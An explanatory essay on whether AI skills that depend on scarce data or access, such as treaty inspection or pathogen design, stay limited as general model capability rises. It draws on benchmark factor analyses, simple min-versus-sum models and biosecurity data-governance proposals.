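# Data and access bottlenecks that limit particular AI skills whatever a model's general capability

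## What it means for an AI skill to depend on data or access

An AI model can prove new theorems and still be unable to say what two governments agreed in a closed negotiation last week. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. That ability does not help with the negotiation, because the outcome is in a confidential note and the memories of the people who were in the room. A model with access to neither can only guess.

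A skill has a *data bottleneck* when the model lacks training or reference data for it, and an *access bottleneck* when the model lacks live information, equipment, a site or permission at the moment of use. Better reasoning may not help much with either, and that possibility matters for AI safety. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things, so it seems hard to arrange for helpful skills (such as checking compliance with an arms treaty) to arrive before dangerous ones (such as helping to build the weapons). Skills that depend on a scarce input may be an exception, if general ability can't make up for a lack of that input.

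### The general capability factor

The evidence that skills rise together comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people, whose scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed that a single hidden variable explained this. Krakauer (2026) applied his idea to language models instead of people in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

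The method starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales each column to have a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. Krakauer had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, so the total variance was 5. The first component accounted for 4.50 of that, or 90%. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, each component would have accounted for about 1, or 20%. The *general capability factor* is this first component, which accounts for most of the variation in models' scores.

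How much of the variation in benchmark scores general capability explains depends on which models and tests are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found about half. Epoch AI used a broader set of tests with more gaps and had to estimate the missing scores, which may explain some of the difference. Earlier studies disagreed on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one that found three, with an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, and another that found a general factor loading on every test, with an average of 0.73.

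Epoch AI also publishes the factor as a running score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that links a model's index value to its expected score, and it infers the benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks. This puts two models on the same scale even if the older one's tests have since become too easy to be useful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with IQ, the size of a step on the scale depends on modelling assumptions, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises this objection to every measure of this kind. But rank order is enough to tell which skills are correlated.

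Models rank in a similar order on different benchmarks, even when the benchmarks test different skills. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how each pair ranked the models that had taken both. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a coding test typically predicts the ranking on a mathematics test nearly as well as another mathematics test does.

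Some of this agreement arises because the benchmarks cover models released years apart. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 at almost anything, so two benchmarks that both span those years will rank models similarly even if they have little else in common. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete and has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI noted elsewhere that this helps explain high correlations on tests where current models do differ. Disagreements are easier to see when a benchmark covers only a year's releases.

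In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five benchmarks. Removing the time trend lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. This suggests that the passage of time inflates the factor but doesn't create it, though with only 19 models the estimates are rough.

### What remains without the main dimension

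After setting aside the main component, Epoch AI found only one other that stood out from noise, and it barely did. Models that scored high on this second component did well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer through many steps, and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten benchmark pairs turned negative, with a mean of −0.24. Most of this follows from the subtraction itself, because when five tests load about equally on a component, their remainders must sum to roughly zero, which alone pushes the average correlation towards −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with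 short programming tasks (0.53).

Differences like these persist among recent models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. That three-point gap is small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

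For bottlenecks, the reason one dimension dominates matters more than the fact that it does. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic invested in agentic coding and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, developers can keep every score rising as long as they can get the right training data, but a skill whose data nobody can buy would stop improving with the others.

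*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) comes close to separating general ability from preparation by giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. Rankings that had conflicted across benchmarks then came into agreement, and the table of scores became essentially "rank one", meaning that multiplying one number per model by one number per benchmark nearly reproduces it. Much of the earlier disagreement must therefore have come from unequal preparation. This is good evidence for a general factor, but only when every model gets the relevant training material, a condition that secret domains do not meet.

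### The dissent from ADeLe

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure a model's abilities separately instead of giving it a single score. For their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), they wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a question can place on a model, including logical reasoning, attention and five branches of knowledge. Each demand is graded from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o then used the rubrics to grade 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher.

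The 15 models tested had different profiles of strengths and weaknesses. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, and small models lacked it even when their developers had trained them to imitate larger ones. Training a model to reason step by step improved other abilities, such as logic, quantitative reasoning and modelling other people's beliefs. A small reasoning model can therefore reason well for its size but know rather little.

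This is less of a contradiction than it looks. One dimension can carry three quarters of the variance in a table while individual models still have visible strengths and weaknesses. The researchers also chose the 18 scales in advance, so 18 different readings do not prove 18 independent abilities. But the split between knowledge and reasoning does bear on bottlenecks, because it means that better reasoning need not bring more knowledge with it. Size has its own limit here. A larger model can retain more of what was in its training data, and it cannot retain a document that was never there. (The strongest model in the sample was OpenAI's o1, now several generations old, and the knowledge in question was the kind that schools and universities teach.)

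The ADeLe Team also objects that factor analysis relies on differences between models, so an ability that nearly every model of a generation lacks never appears as a factor. If someone added a column of questions about a confidential inspection log, every model would score near zero, the column would have almost no variance, and the general factor would look as dominant as before.

In practice hardly anyone adds such a column. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and a test can become widely used only if its makers are free to share it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, whereas real work requires a model to gather context. They instead tested models on Epoch AI's own office tasks. By November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable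 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the capabilities index. Missing context is only one possible reason they fell short.

Commercial benchmark makers do use non-public material, though getting it takes effort. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, worked with 14 specialised data partners to produce 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. They left out government work because they expect frontier models to matter more elsewhere. The correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 thus describe skills that someone could and wanted to put into a shareable test, and are weak evidence about intelligence analysis or treaty inspection.

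### Three scarce inputs

*Training data* is what a model learns from before anyone uses the model. Some information is missing from this data because it is classified or commercially private, and some because nobody ever wrote it down. Once a model has learned a skill from data, every copy of the model has that skill.

*Context* is information that a user or a connected system gives the model at the time of use, such as a file, a database or this morning's cable from an embassy. Information about last week's negotiation has to be supplied this way, because even a model trained on the entire diplomatic archive would have finished training before the negotiation took place. Whoever holds the context can decide task by task whether to provide it.

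*Feedback from the physical world* is the result of physically trying something. A model can attempt thousands of formal proofs in a day because a computer can check each one quickly, but a cell culture takes days to grow or fail, and a radiation detector has to be next to the object it measures. Much of what people learn from physical trials is *tacit knowledge*, know-how gained by practice that is hard to write down, so training data tends to be scarce where feedback is scarce.

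### A simple model of G and D

Let G be a model's general capability and D the amount of relevant domain input it has, both in arbitrary units. Performance at a skill depends on both, and they can combine in two extreme ways. In one, the smaller quantity sets the limit, and performance is min(G, D). In the other, more of either quantity makes up for less of the other, and performance is G + D.

| Case | G | D | min(G, D) | G + D |
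|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Better model, same input | 100 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Same model, more input | 50 | 40 | 40 | 90 |

The two columns are not on a common scale, so only changes within a column are meaningful. With D at 20, doubling G from 50 to 100 leaves performance unchanged under the minimum but raises the sum from 70 to 120. Doubling D from 20 to 40 doubles performance under the minimum but adds only 20 to the sum.

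Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, draw a similar distinction between *compensatory* and *noncompensatory* models, which *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) sets out for language models. In a compensatory model the abilities add up, so strength in one offsets weakness in another. In a noncompensatory model each ability has its own probability of success, and the overall probability is their product. Suppose a language model has a 0.2 chance of holding the facts a task needs. Raising its chance of reasoning correctly from 0.5 to 1 then raises its overall chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20. Better general capability can't raise it further, because the chance of holding the facts is still 0.2.

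Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a shortfall in one ability is enough to predict failure. A model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The second ability falls short by 2, and the surplus of 3 in the third does not make up for it.

*Substitution* means using something else in place of a missing input, such as better reasoning, simulated data or purchased data. A capable model may also raise its own D by finding public traces of a secret or working out what the document probably contains. People who disagree about bottlenecks mostly accept that inputs help. They differ on how far substitutes can replace those inputs, which can vary by skill. For example, reasoning will not recover the exact text of a secret annex, but it may predict much of what each side could have accepted.

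### A two-way test

A poor score alone isn't enough to identify its cause, so finding a bottleneck takes two comparisons. The first tests the same model with and without the missing input. The second tests a weaker and a stronger model with the input held fixed. If performance jumps in the first comparison and hardly moves in the second, the skill is close to min(G, D) and the input limits it. If the stronger model closes the gap without the added input, the input was replaceable. If supplying the input changes nothing, the problem was probably the model's reasoning.

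*OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) reports something close to the first comparison. Its 133 questions are about figures in 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, published over nearly a century. Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered fewer than 5% correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with access to the web. When given the documents, they answered an average of 34.1% correctly.

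The second comparison combines results from separate sources. OpenAI reports that, with the documents supplied, GPT-5.5 made 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4 and became the first model to pass 50%. Without the documents, Databricks had found that models answered about 2% of questions correctly on an earlier version of the benchmark, and later models still scored under 5%, though on a different set of questions. General capability therefore raised scores much more when models had the documents. This fits the noncompensatory pattern because the documents were necessary, but they were not sufficient, since models before GPT-5.5 got at least half the questions wrong even with them.

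Treasury figures make a bottleneck easier to find because nobody can deduce a number in an old table from first principles. Outsiders could run the experiment because the figures are public. For classified or confidential material, only the holders can carry out the first comparison, and they have little reason to publish the result. The second comparison is flawed because a new model has usually learned from newer and more specialised data than its predecessor, so G and D change together. Data-filtering experiments, in which researchers remove a subject from the training data and see whether the skill still appears, partly avoid this problem.

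### Sequencing

*Sequencing* means influencing which AI skills arrive first, so that protective or cooperative ones precede dangerous ones. How long it can delay a dangerous skill depends on whether skill level is the minimum of general capability (G) and data or access (D), or their sum. Suppose G starts at 50, a protective skill has D = 60, and a dangerous one has D = 20. If skill level is the minimum and a skill becomes useful at 50, the protective skill is useful at once, while the dangerous one stays at 20 however capable models become, until someone obtains more of the data or access it needs. If skill level is the sum and the threshold is 100, the protective skill is again useful at once, at 110, but the dangerous one starts at 70 and becomes useful when G reaches 80.

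In the first case, therefore, withholding an input works for as long as it is withheld. In the second, it only delays the skill until G rises from 50 to 80, which could take years or a few months depending on the pace of progress. In both cases, the plan works only if the two skills depend on different inputs. If the same laboratory records would train a model to detect a pathogen and to make one, controlling them delays both skills.

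## The case that scarce inputs let society choose which skills come first

The idea of steering the order in which technologies arrive predates language models. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that no ban on a commercially valuable technology could prevent every breach, and that with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could affect how fast each technology develops and, to some extent, which comes first. He called this approach *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

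Bostrom was pessimistic about banning technologies "that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". Software looks like the hardest of these to ban, since anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. People who see bottlenecks as an opportunity reply that some AI skills do rely on a rare material, namely data.

Bostrom treated superintelligence as a single item in the sequence, and he wanted it early because it could help with other dangers. General capability tends to raise all AI skills together, so society needs something like data to separate them if it wants to choose which come first.

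### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some skills need inputs that reasoning can't supply, however capable the model is.
2. Those inputs have identifiable owners, or only a few institutions can produce them.
3. The owners can withhold the inputs or release them, and can choose who receives them.
4. The owners can therefore influence when each skill arrives, even while general capability rises everywhere.

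*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives the best general reason to believe the first premise. It contrasts biology with chess and Go. The rules of those games are fully known, so a program can improve by playing against itself, without any further data. Nobody knows the rules that connect a virus's genome to the disease it causes, so a model has to learn the pattern from measurements. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment.

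The National Academies committee then assessed three kinds of biological design. As of early 2025, AI tools could already redesign toxins. They were much weaker at modifying existing pathogens to make them more virulent, partly because the datasets were insufficient. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Capability fell as data became scarcer, as the argument predicts. But the tasks also became more complex as data became scarcer, so the comparison can't show how much of the difficulty was due to data.

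The argument about who owns the inputs depends on how expensive they are to produce. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, point out that computing power and coding skill are increasingly easy to obtain, while biological data still take money and expertise to produce. Production is also concentrated, and the case for American leadership in the podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) rests on the fact that laboratories in the United States generate most of the highest-risk data. Outside biology, the owners can be even easier to identify, because a foreign ministry holds its own cables and an inspectorate holds its own logs.

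Withholding data also takes effect earlier than most AI safety measures. Developers usually try to control what a model learns, who can copy it or which requests it refuses. These protections are weak for an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a user can retrain the model on whatever its developer left out. People outside a trusted group can't do this if they don't have the data. Bloomfield and colleagues add that this would make it safer to release biological models openly, so data controls could let developers place fewer restrictions on the models themselves.

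### Withholding inputs to dangerous skills

Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict access to a small part of biological data and leave the vast majority open. Their main concern is *functional data*, meaning measurements that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it escapes immunity. They would place tighter controls on such data as the risk increases. As evidence that the data matter, they cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, that did worse on virus-related tasks after their developers left viral data out of training.

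More than 100 biosecurity researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting held 50 years after the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the safety of early genetic engineering. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, said that with open-weight biological models under development around the world, limiting access to sensitive pathogen data "might be one of the most promising avenues for risk reduction", as Iraola Iribarren (2026) reports in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*.

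Much pathogen data is already public, and Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, agrees that trying to withdraw it would probably be futile and could harm public health. But she argues that most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet, so its producers can manage access before any copies become public. Bloomfield and colleagues also aim their rules at newly created data.

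Supporters are fairly modest about what this would achieve. BlueDot, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, describes the goal as delay. Controls "could buy meaningful time", according to its *Build biological data access controls*, but nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm that they would. Jassi Pannu, another co-author of the Bloomfield paper, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that forecasters have repeatedly failed to predict AI capabilities, and that it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes without knowing when they might occur. This is a reason to accept weaker evidence than usual, provided that the controls do little harm. But they may hinder the response to epidemics. The World Health Organization considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*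 (2025), a review of the field. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak.

The National Academies committee emphasizes that missing datasets limit AI skills, but it rejects withholding data as a way to control which skills models gain. It argues that researchers can't easily tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction. They therefore can't identify in advance the data points that would teach a model to increase a virus's virulence, while keeping those that would teach it to make a harmless virus for delivering a vaccine. The main option left is to exclude large amounts of data, which the committee considers impractical and more likely to hinder research.

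The committee would instead treat the appearance of a large dataset as an early warning that a new biological skill may follow, because a model needs such a dataset before it can acquire the skill. It therefore recommends an "if-then" strategy. For example, if someone establishes clear links between viral sequences and virulence, evaluators should test whether models can predict or design virulence. The committee also wants federal agencies to fund public datasets for biological AI.

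This disagreement is partly about scope. Bloomfield and colleagues propose to restrict a small share of future data, not large amounts of existing data, so the committee's complaint about impracticality applies less to them. The committee's point that the same data can have both harmful and beneficial uses is harder to answer. A measurement of how well a viral variant escapes antibodies could help someone design a more dangerous virus or a better vaccine. Bloomfield and colleagues want legitimate researchers to keep access for this reason, so their plan has more effect on who gets a skill first than on which skill comes first.

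### Supplying inputs to protective and cooperative skills

The other half of the case is for accelerating AI applications that would help humanity get through dangerous periods. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make it in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Their candidates include forecasting tools, automated negotiation, treaty verification, AI safety research and monitoring for pandemic pathogens.

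One of their main proposals is to build the datasets these applications will need. Someone who wants AI to help leaders avoid bad decisions could collect examples of past errors. A research field that wants to automate its work could save the working notes and conversations that usually disappear once a paper is finished. They also recommend tests that score a model automatically, such as a benchmark for negotiation tools, so that the model can learn from its own attempts. Where good data is the main obstacle, a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting the data.

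The purpose of gathering scarce inputs early is to have them ready when general capability catches up. Suppose a treaty-monitoring skill and a dangerous skill need equally strong models. The data for the dangerous skill is already public, but the monitoring dataset takes two years to assemble. If that work begins only when the model arrives, the dangerous skill comes two years earlier. If the dataset is ready by then, the two skills arrive together, but monitoring still can't come first because both skills depend on the model. Reversing the order would take something more, such as a protective skill that works with a weaker model, or a delay to the dangerous one.

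Speeding up an application by a few months can still matter when AI is improving quickly. If a defence would otherwise arrive three months after the threat it addresses, speeding it up by four months means it arrives before the threat. Forethought expects that obviously profitable or fashionable applications can be sped up only a little, perhaps by weeks or months, while less commercially attractive ones might be sped up by many months or even years.

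In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt explain why their programme, which they describe as a form of differential technological development, focuses on speeding up beneficial technologies rather than slowing down others. Slowing a technology usually needs broad agreement, since "if anyone makes the breakthrough, the breakthrough is made", and other investors can replace those who drop out. One group can build a useful dataset without anyone's permission. Speeding up is also less likely to make enemies, because few people object to faster progress on beneficial tools.

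They prefer datasets to some other forms of acceleration, such as *scaffolding*, because datasets should stay useful for longer. Scaffolding is the software around a model that breaks up its task, gives it tools and checks its work. It can improve performance a lot, but the next model may not need it or may not work with it. A good dataset can train or test many generations of models. They acknowledge that whole approaches can become obsolete, as earlier translation software did when deep learning arrived.

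The appendices also contain the main objections to the plan. Companies might have built the same dataset anyway, so a philanthropist would only displace their work. Automation might also make the dataset trivially cheap to reproduce later. Forethought therefore recommends choosing applications that the market neglects, and work that will be slow to automate because it needs human input or experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. That advice favours scarce inputs, though the proposal is not specifically about secret or restricted data.

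Scarcity makes it harder to act alone, however. Anyone can write a negotiation benchmark with invented countries, but only governments can supply the record of what their negotiators offered, and a useful record of a two-sided negotiation may need the consent of both. The claim that one party can act without permission is therefore stronger for data that a group can create itself than for data that already belongs to someone else.

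Health agencies and research funders already supply data for protective purposes. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (2026) cites the Disease X knowledge base, which CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, built to support rapid responses to new pandemics. Other efforts are much less selective. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in November 2026, describes a Senate bill to set standards for making certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models. Better data of every kind would probably speed up medicine, but it would also speed up misuse unless someone carefully chose the datasets or the recipients.

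Steph Guerra led a study of AI and biological weapons at the research organisation RAND. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she calls for "biodata factories" to produce the data needed to cure diseases, and for tiered access that would reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. Her proposal suits biology because a new facility can set its access rules before it produces any data.

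### What the view has to show

Society can use scarce inputs to choose which skills come first only if those inputs are hard to replace. Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly assume this. They think cells and organisms are too complex and noisy for a model to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone, which is why they consider functional data so important. But they also cite several models that predict viral fitness using only sequences, and they accept that their framework would need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts already doubt that leaving out pathogen data has much effect, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

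Withholding data also works only if there are few independent sources. If five laboratories can produce the same measurements, all five have to keep them back, whereas a protective project needs only one of them to cooperate. American dominance in high-risk biological data helps for now, but Bloomfield and colleagues expect their framework to work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Counting the sources may also be difficult. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) warns that outsiders can't easily judge what models trained on proprietary or state-controlled datasets can do.

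Finally, the owners have to keep the data from leaking until defences against the dangerous skill are in use. Data is easy to copy, and anyone who obtains a leaked dataset can use it to retrain an open-weight model and publish the result. Securing the original dataset after that achieves very little. If the defences need five years and the data leaks after two, the owners have delayed the dangerous skill, but it still arrives before the defences.

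## The case that general capability wears these limits away

An owner who prevents leaks can still lose control of an input if developers can get the same skill without it. People who doubt that bottlenecks will last expect this to happen routinely. They think that as general capability rises, models will need less of each scarce input and get better at producing replacements for it.

### The bitter lesson

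The best-known source of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods exploiting computing power beat methods built on specialist knowledge "by a large margin". In chess, for example, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of relying on specialist knowledge because they plan as if computing power were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper.

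Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" doesn't show that models can do without scarce data. It is about knowledge that researchers build in by hand, such as the grandmasters' rules of thumb that helped early chess programs and later became unnecessary. Extending its argument to scarce data means treating a confidential archive like those rules, but the general methods that won often needed more data than the ones they replaced.

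In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) address that gap. They expect a new generation of AI agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience instead of human data. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems and needed scarce human-written proofs only to get started. It began with about 100,000 of these formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

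The economist Brad DeLong republished Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2025). He accepts that computing power plus general methods keeps winning, but asks which kinds of problem this holds for.

### Five ways to replace a missing input

Developers can sometimes infer a hidden fact from public clues. In September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The rumours contained no mathematics, but they suggested that a solution was within reach, so OpenAI set an internal model to work on all the open problems. According to a company account quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, about 88 hours later it had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down.

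According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and a colleague had used on a related one, and OpenAI denies this. If OpenAI is right, a rumour was enough to prompt the search, without the hint about the method that Buckmaster alleges it had.

A commercial model's answers also reflect its private training data, and a competitor can collect those answers to train its own model. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks this helps explain why open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. Researchers disagree about how far public sources can replace classified ones in intelligence work.

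Skill can also transfer from a nearby domain. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes how a model settled one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's favourite questions. The mathematician Noga Alon commented that the solution applies fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory, so the missing idea came from outside geometry. A model with no records of arms talks might similarly learn something about bargaining from published trade disputes.

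If no nearby domain is an adequate substitute, a developer can generate synthetic data or let the model practise in simulation. Two copies of a model could play governments with invented interests and negotiate thousands of times. They would get better at finding deals that simulated governments accept, but this would help with real governments only if the simulated ones behave like them.

Experiments can replace data that someone else refuses to share. A company that can't get a rival's measurements of a protein can make the protein and measure it. A better model helps by choosing which experiments to run. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of AI agents analysed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes and identified possible biological mechanisms for scientists to test. AI-run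 laboratories may eventually speed up the testing too.

Developers can also pay experts to create data. A retired weapons inspector can't hand over classified logs, but could write realistic practice cases and mark a model's answers. Some fields may have too few experts who are available and allowed to help.

All five routes change the simple model of a bottleneck. Suppose performance is still min(G, D), where G is general capability and D is domain input, but D now grows with G. Let D = 20 + sG, where s is the amount of domain input that each point of general capability can replace. A skill that becomes useful when performance reaches 50 then arrives at G = 100 if s is 0.3, at G = 600 if s is 0.05, and never if s is 0.

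### Mathematics and cryptography

Substitution works best where a computer can check the model's work. In mathematics the checker is often Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. A model can try an argument, see where Lean rejects it and try again. This requires only computing power, and each attempt can also serve as training data.

In October 2026, an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture of theoretical computer science, without using confidential material. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant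 c greater than zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, which rules out any such constant.

The model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

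Announcements about other famous problems soon followed. In November, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge said that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture linked to prime numbers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026). In December, OpenAI gave two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, is false. One has a Lean version, but nobody has yet translated the other, which uses mathematical tools that Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison jokes that "maybe it is nonsense" and invites readers to have their AIs translate it.

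Cryptography offers similar feedback, since researchers can analyse an attack mathematically and often test it on a scaled-down version of the system. In July 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Halving 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The attack still takes an exponential number of steps. Nobody had deployed HAWK, but it was fairly far along in the evaluation for a future standard.

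These results were also cheap. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for its cryptographic work. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each of ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison notes that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts had failed. If nine out of ten attempts had failed, each success would have cost up to $20,000, still much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

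Some observers expect other fields to follow. The journalist Kevin Roose thinks almost nobody is taking into account the possibility that "the models just keep plowing through every discipline" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

### Where checking is slow

Ceasefires don't provide this kind of feedback. A mediator who proposes one may wait months or years to learn whether it holds, and never learns whether a different proposal would have held longer, because nobody can rerun the war with different terms.

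A biologist can repeat a cell culture, but not quickly. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each takes three weeks, and each depends on the results of the last. The project takes 30 weeks however fast the model runs. Growing a hundred cultures at once lets the biologist test more options in each round, but it doesn't make the cells grow faster. If a better model chooses experiments so well that five rounds are enough, the project takes 15 weeks. This halves the time, but it is a small gain compared with the speed-up in mathematics.

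Lean has limits even within mathematics. It confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what it should. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version of the 3-SAT result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found the statement correct. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem still succeeds, because the question was about inputs that grow without limit. But a skill in treaty inspection or pathogen detection has to work on real cases, and Lean can't test that.

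### Learning more from each example

Defenders of substitution argue that general capability can make up for scarce data even without free feedback. If better models learn more from each example, which researchers call greater *sample efficiency*, they need less scarce data, and a few leaked or purchased records may be enough.

Larger models tend to be more sample-efficient, meaning they need less training text to reach a given *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces this finding to 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues.

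*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested how models learn rare material by mixing extra tasks into ordinary training text at controlled frequencies. When a task was common, model size affected only how quickly models learned it. When each training batch contained just one example, a frequency of about one in four million, the smaller models stopped improving at the task while larger ones continued. The larger models did better even than smaller ones that predicted ordinary text equally well. This suggests that a larger model can learn some rare skills that a smaller one can't learn from the same data. But these tasks were rare only as a share of the text. A model would see 10,000 examples over 10,000 batches, while a foreign ministry may have records of only a dozen comparable negotiations.

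Larger models can even do worse when the whole dataset is small. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026) finds that smaller object-detection models in the YOLO11 family did better than larger ones. Going from half of the training data to all of it raised the smallest model's accuracy score by 0.007 and a large model's by 0.025, so the large model was still short of data. One possible reason large language models differ is that they learn a rare task alongside huge amounts of related text, while these detectors had much less to learn from.

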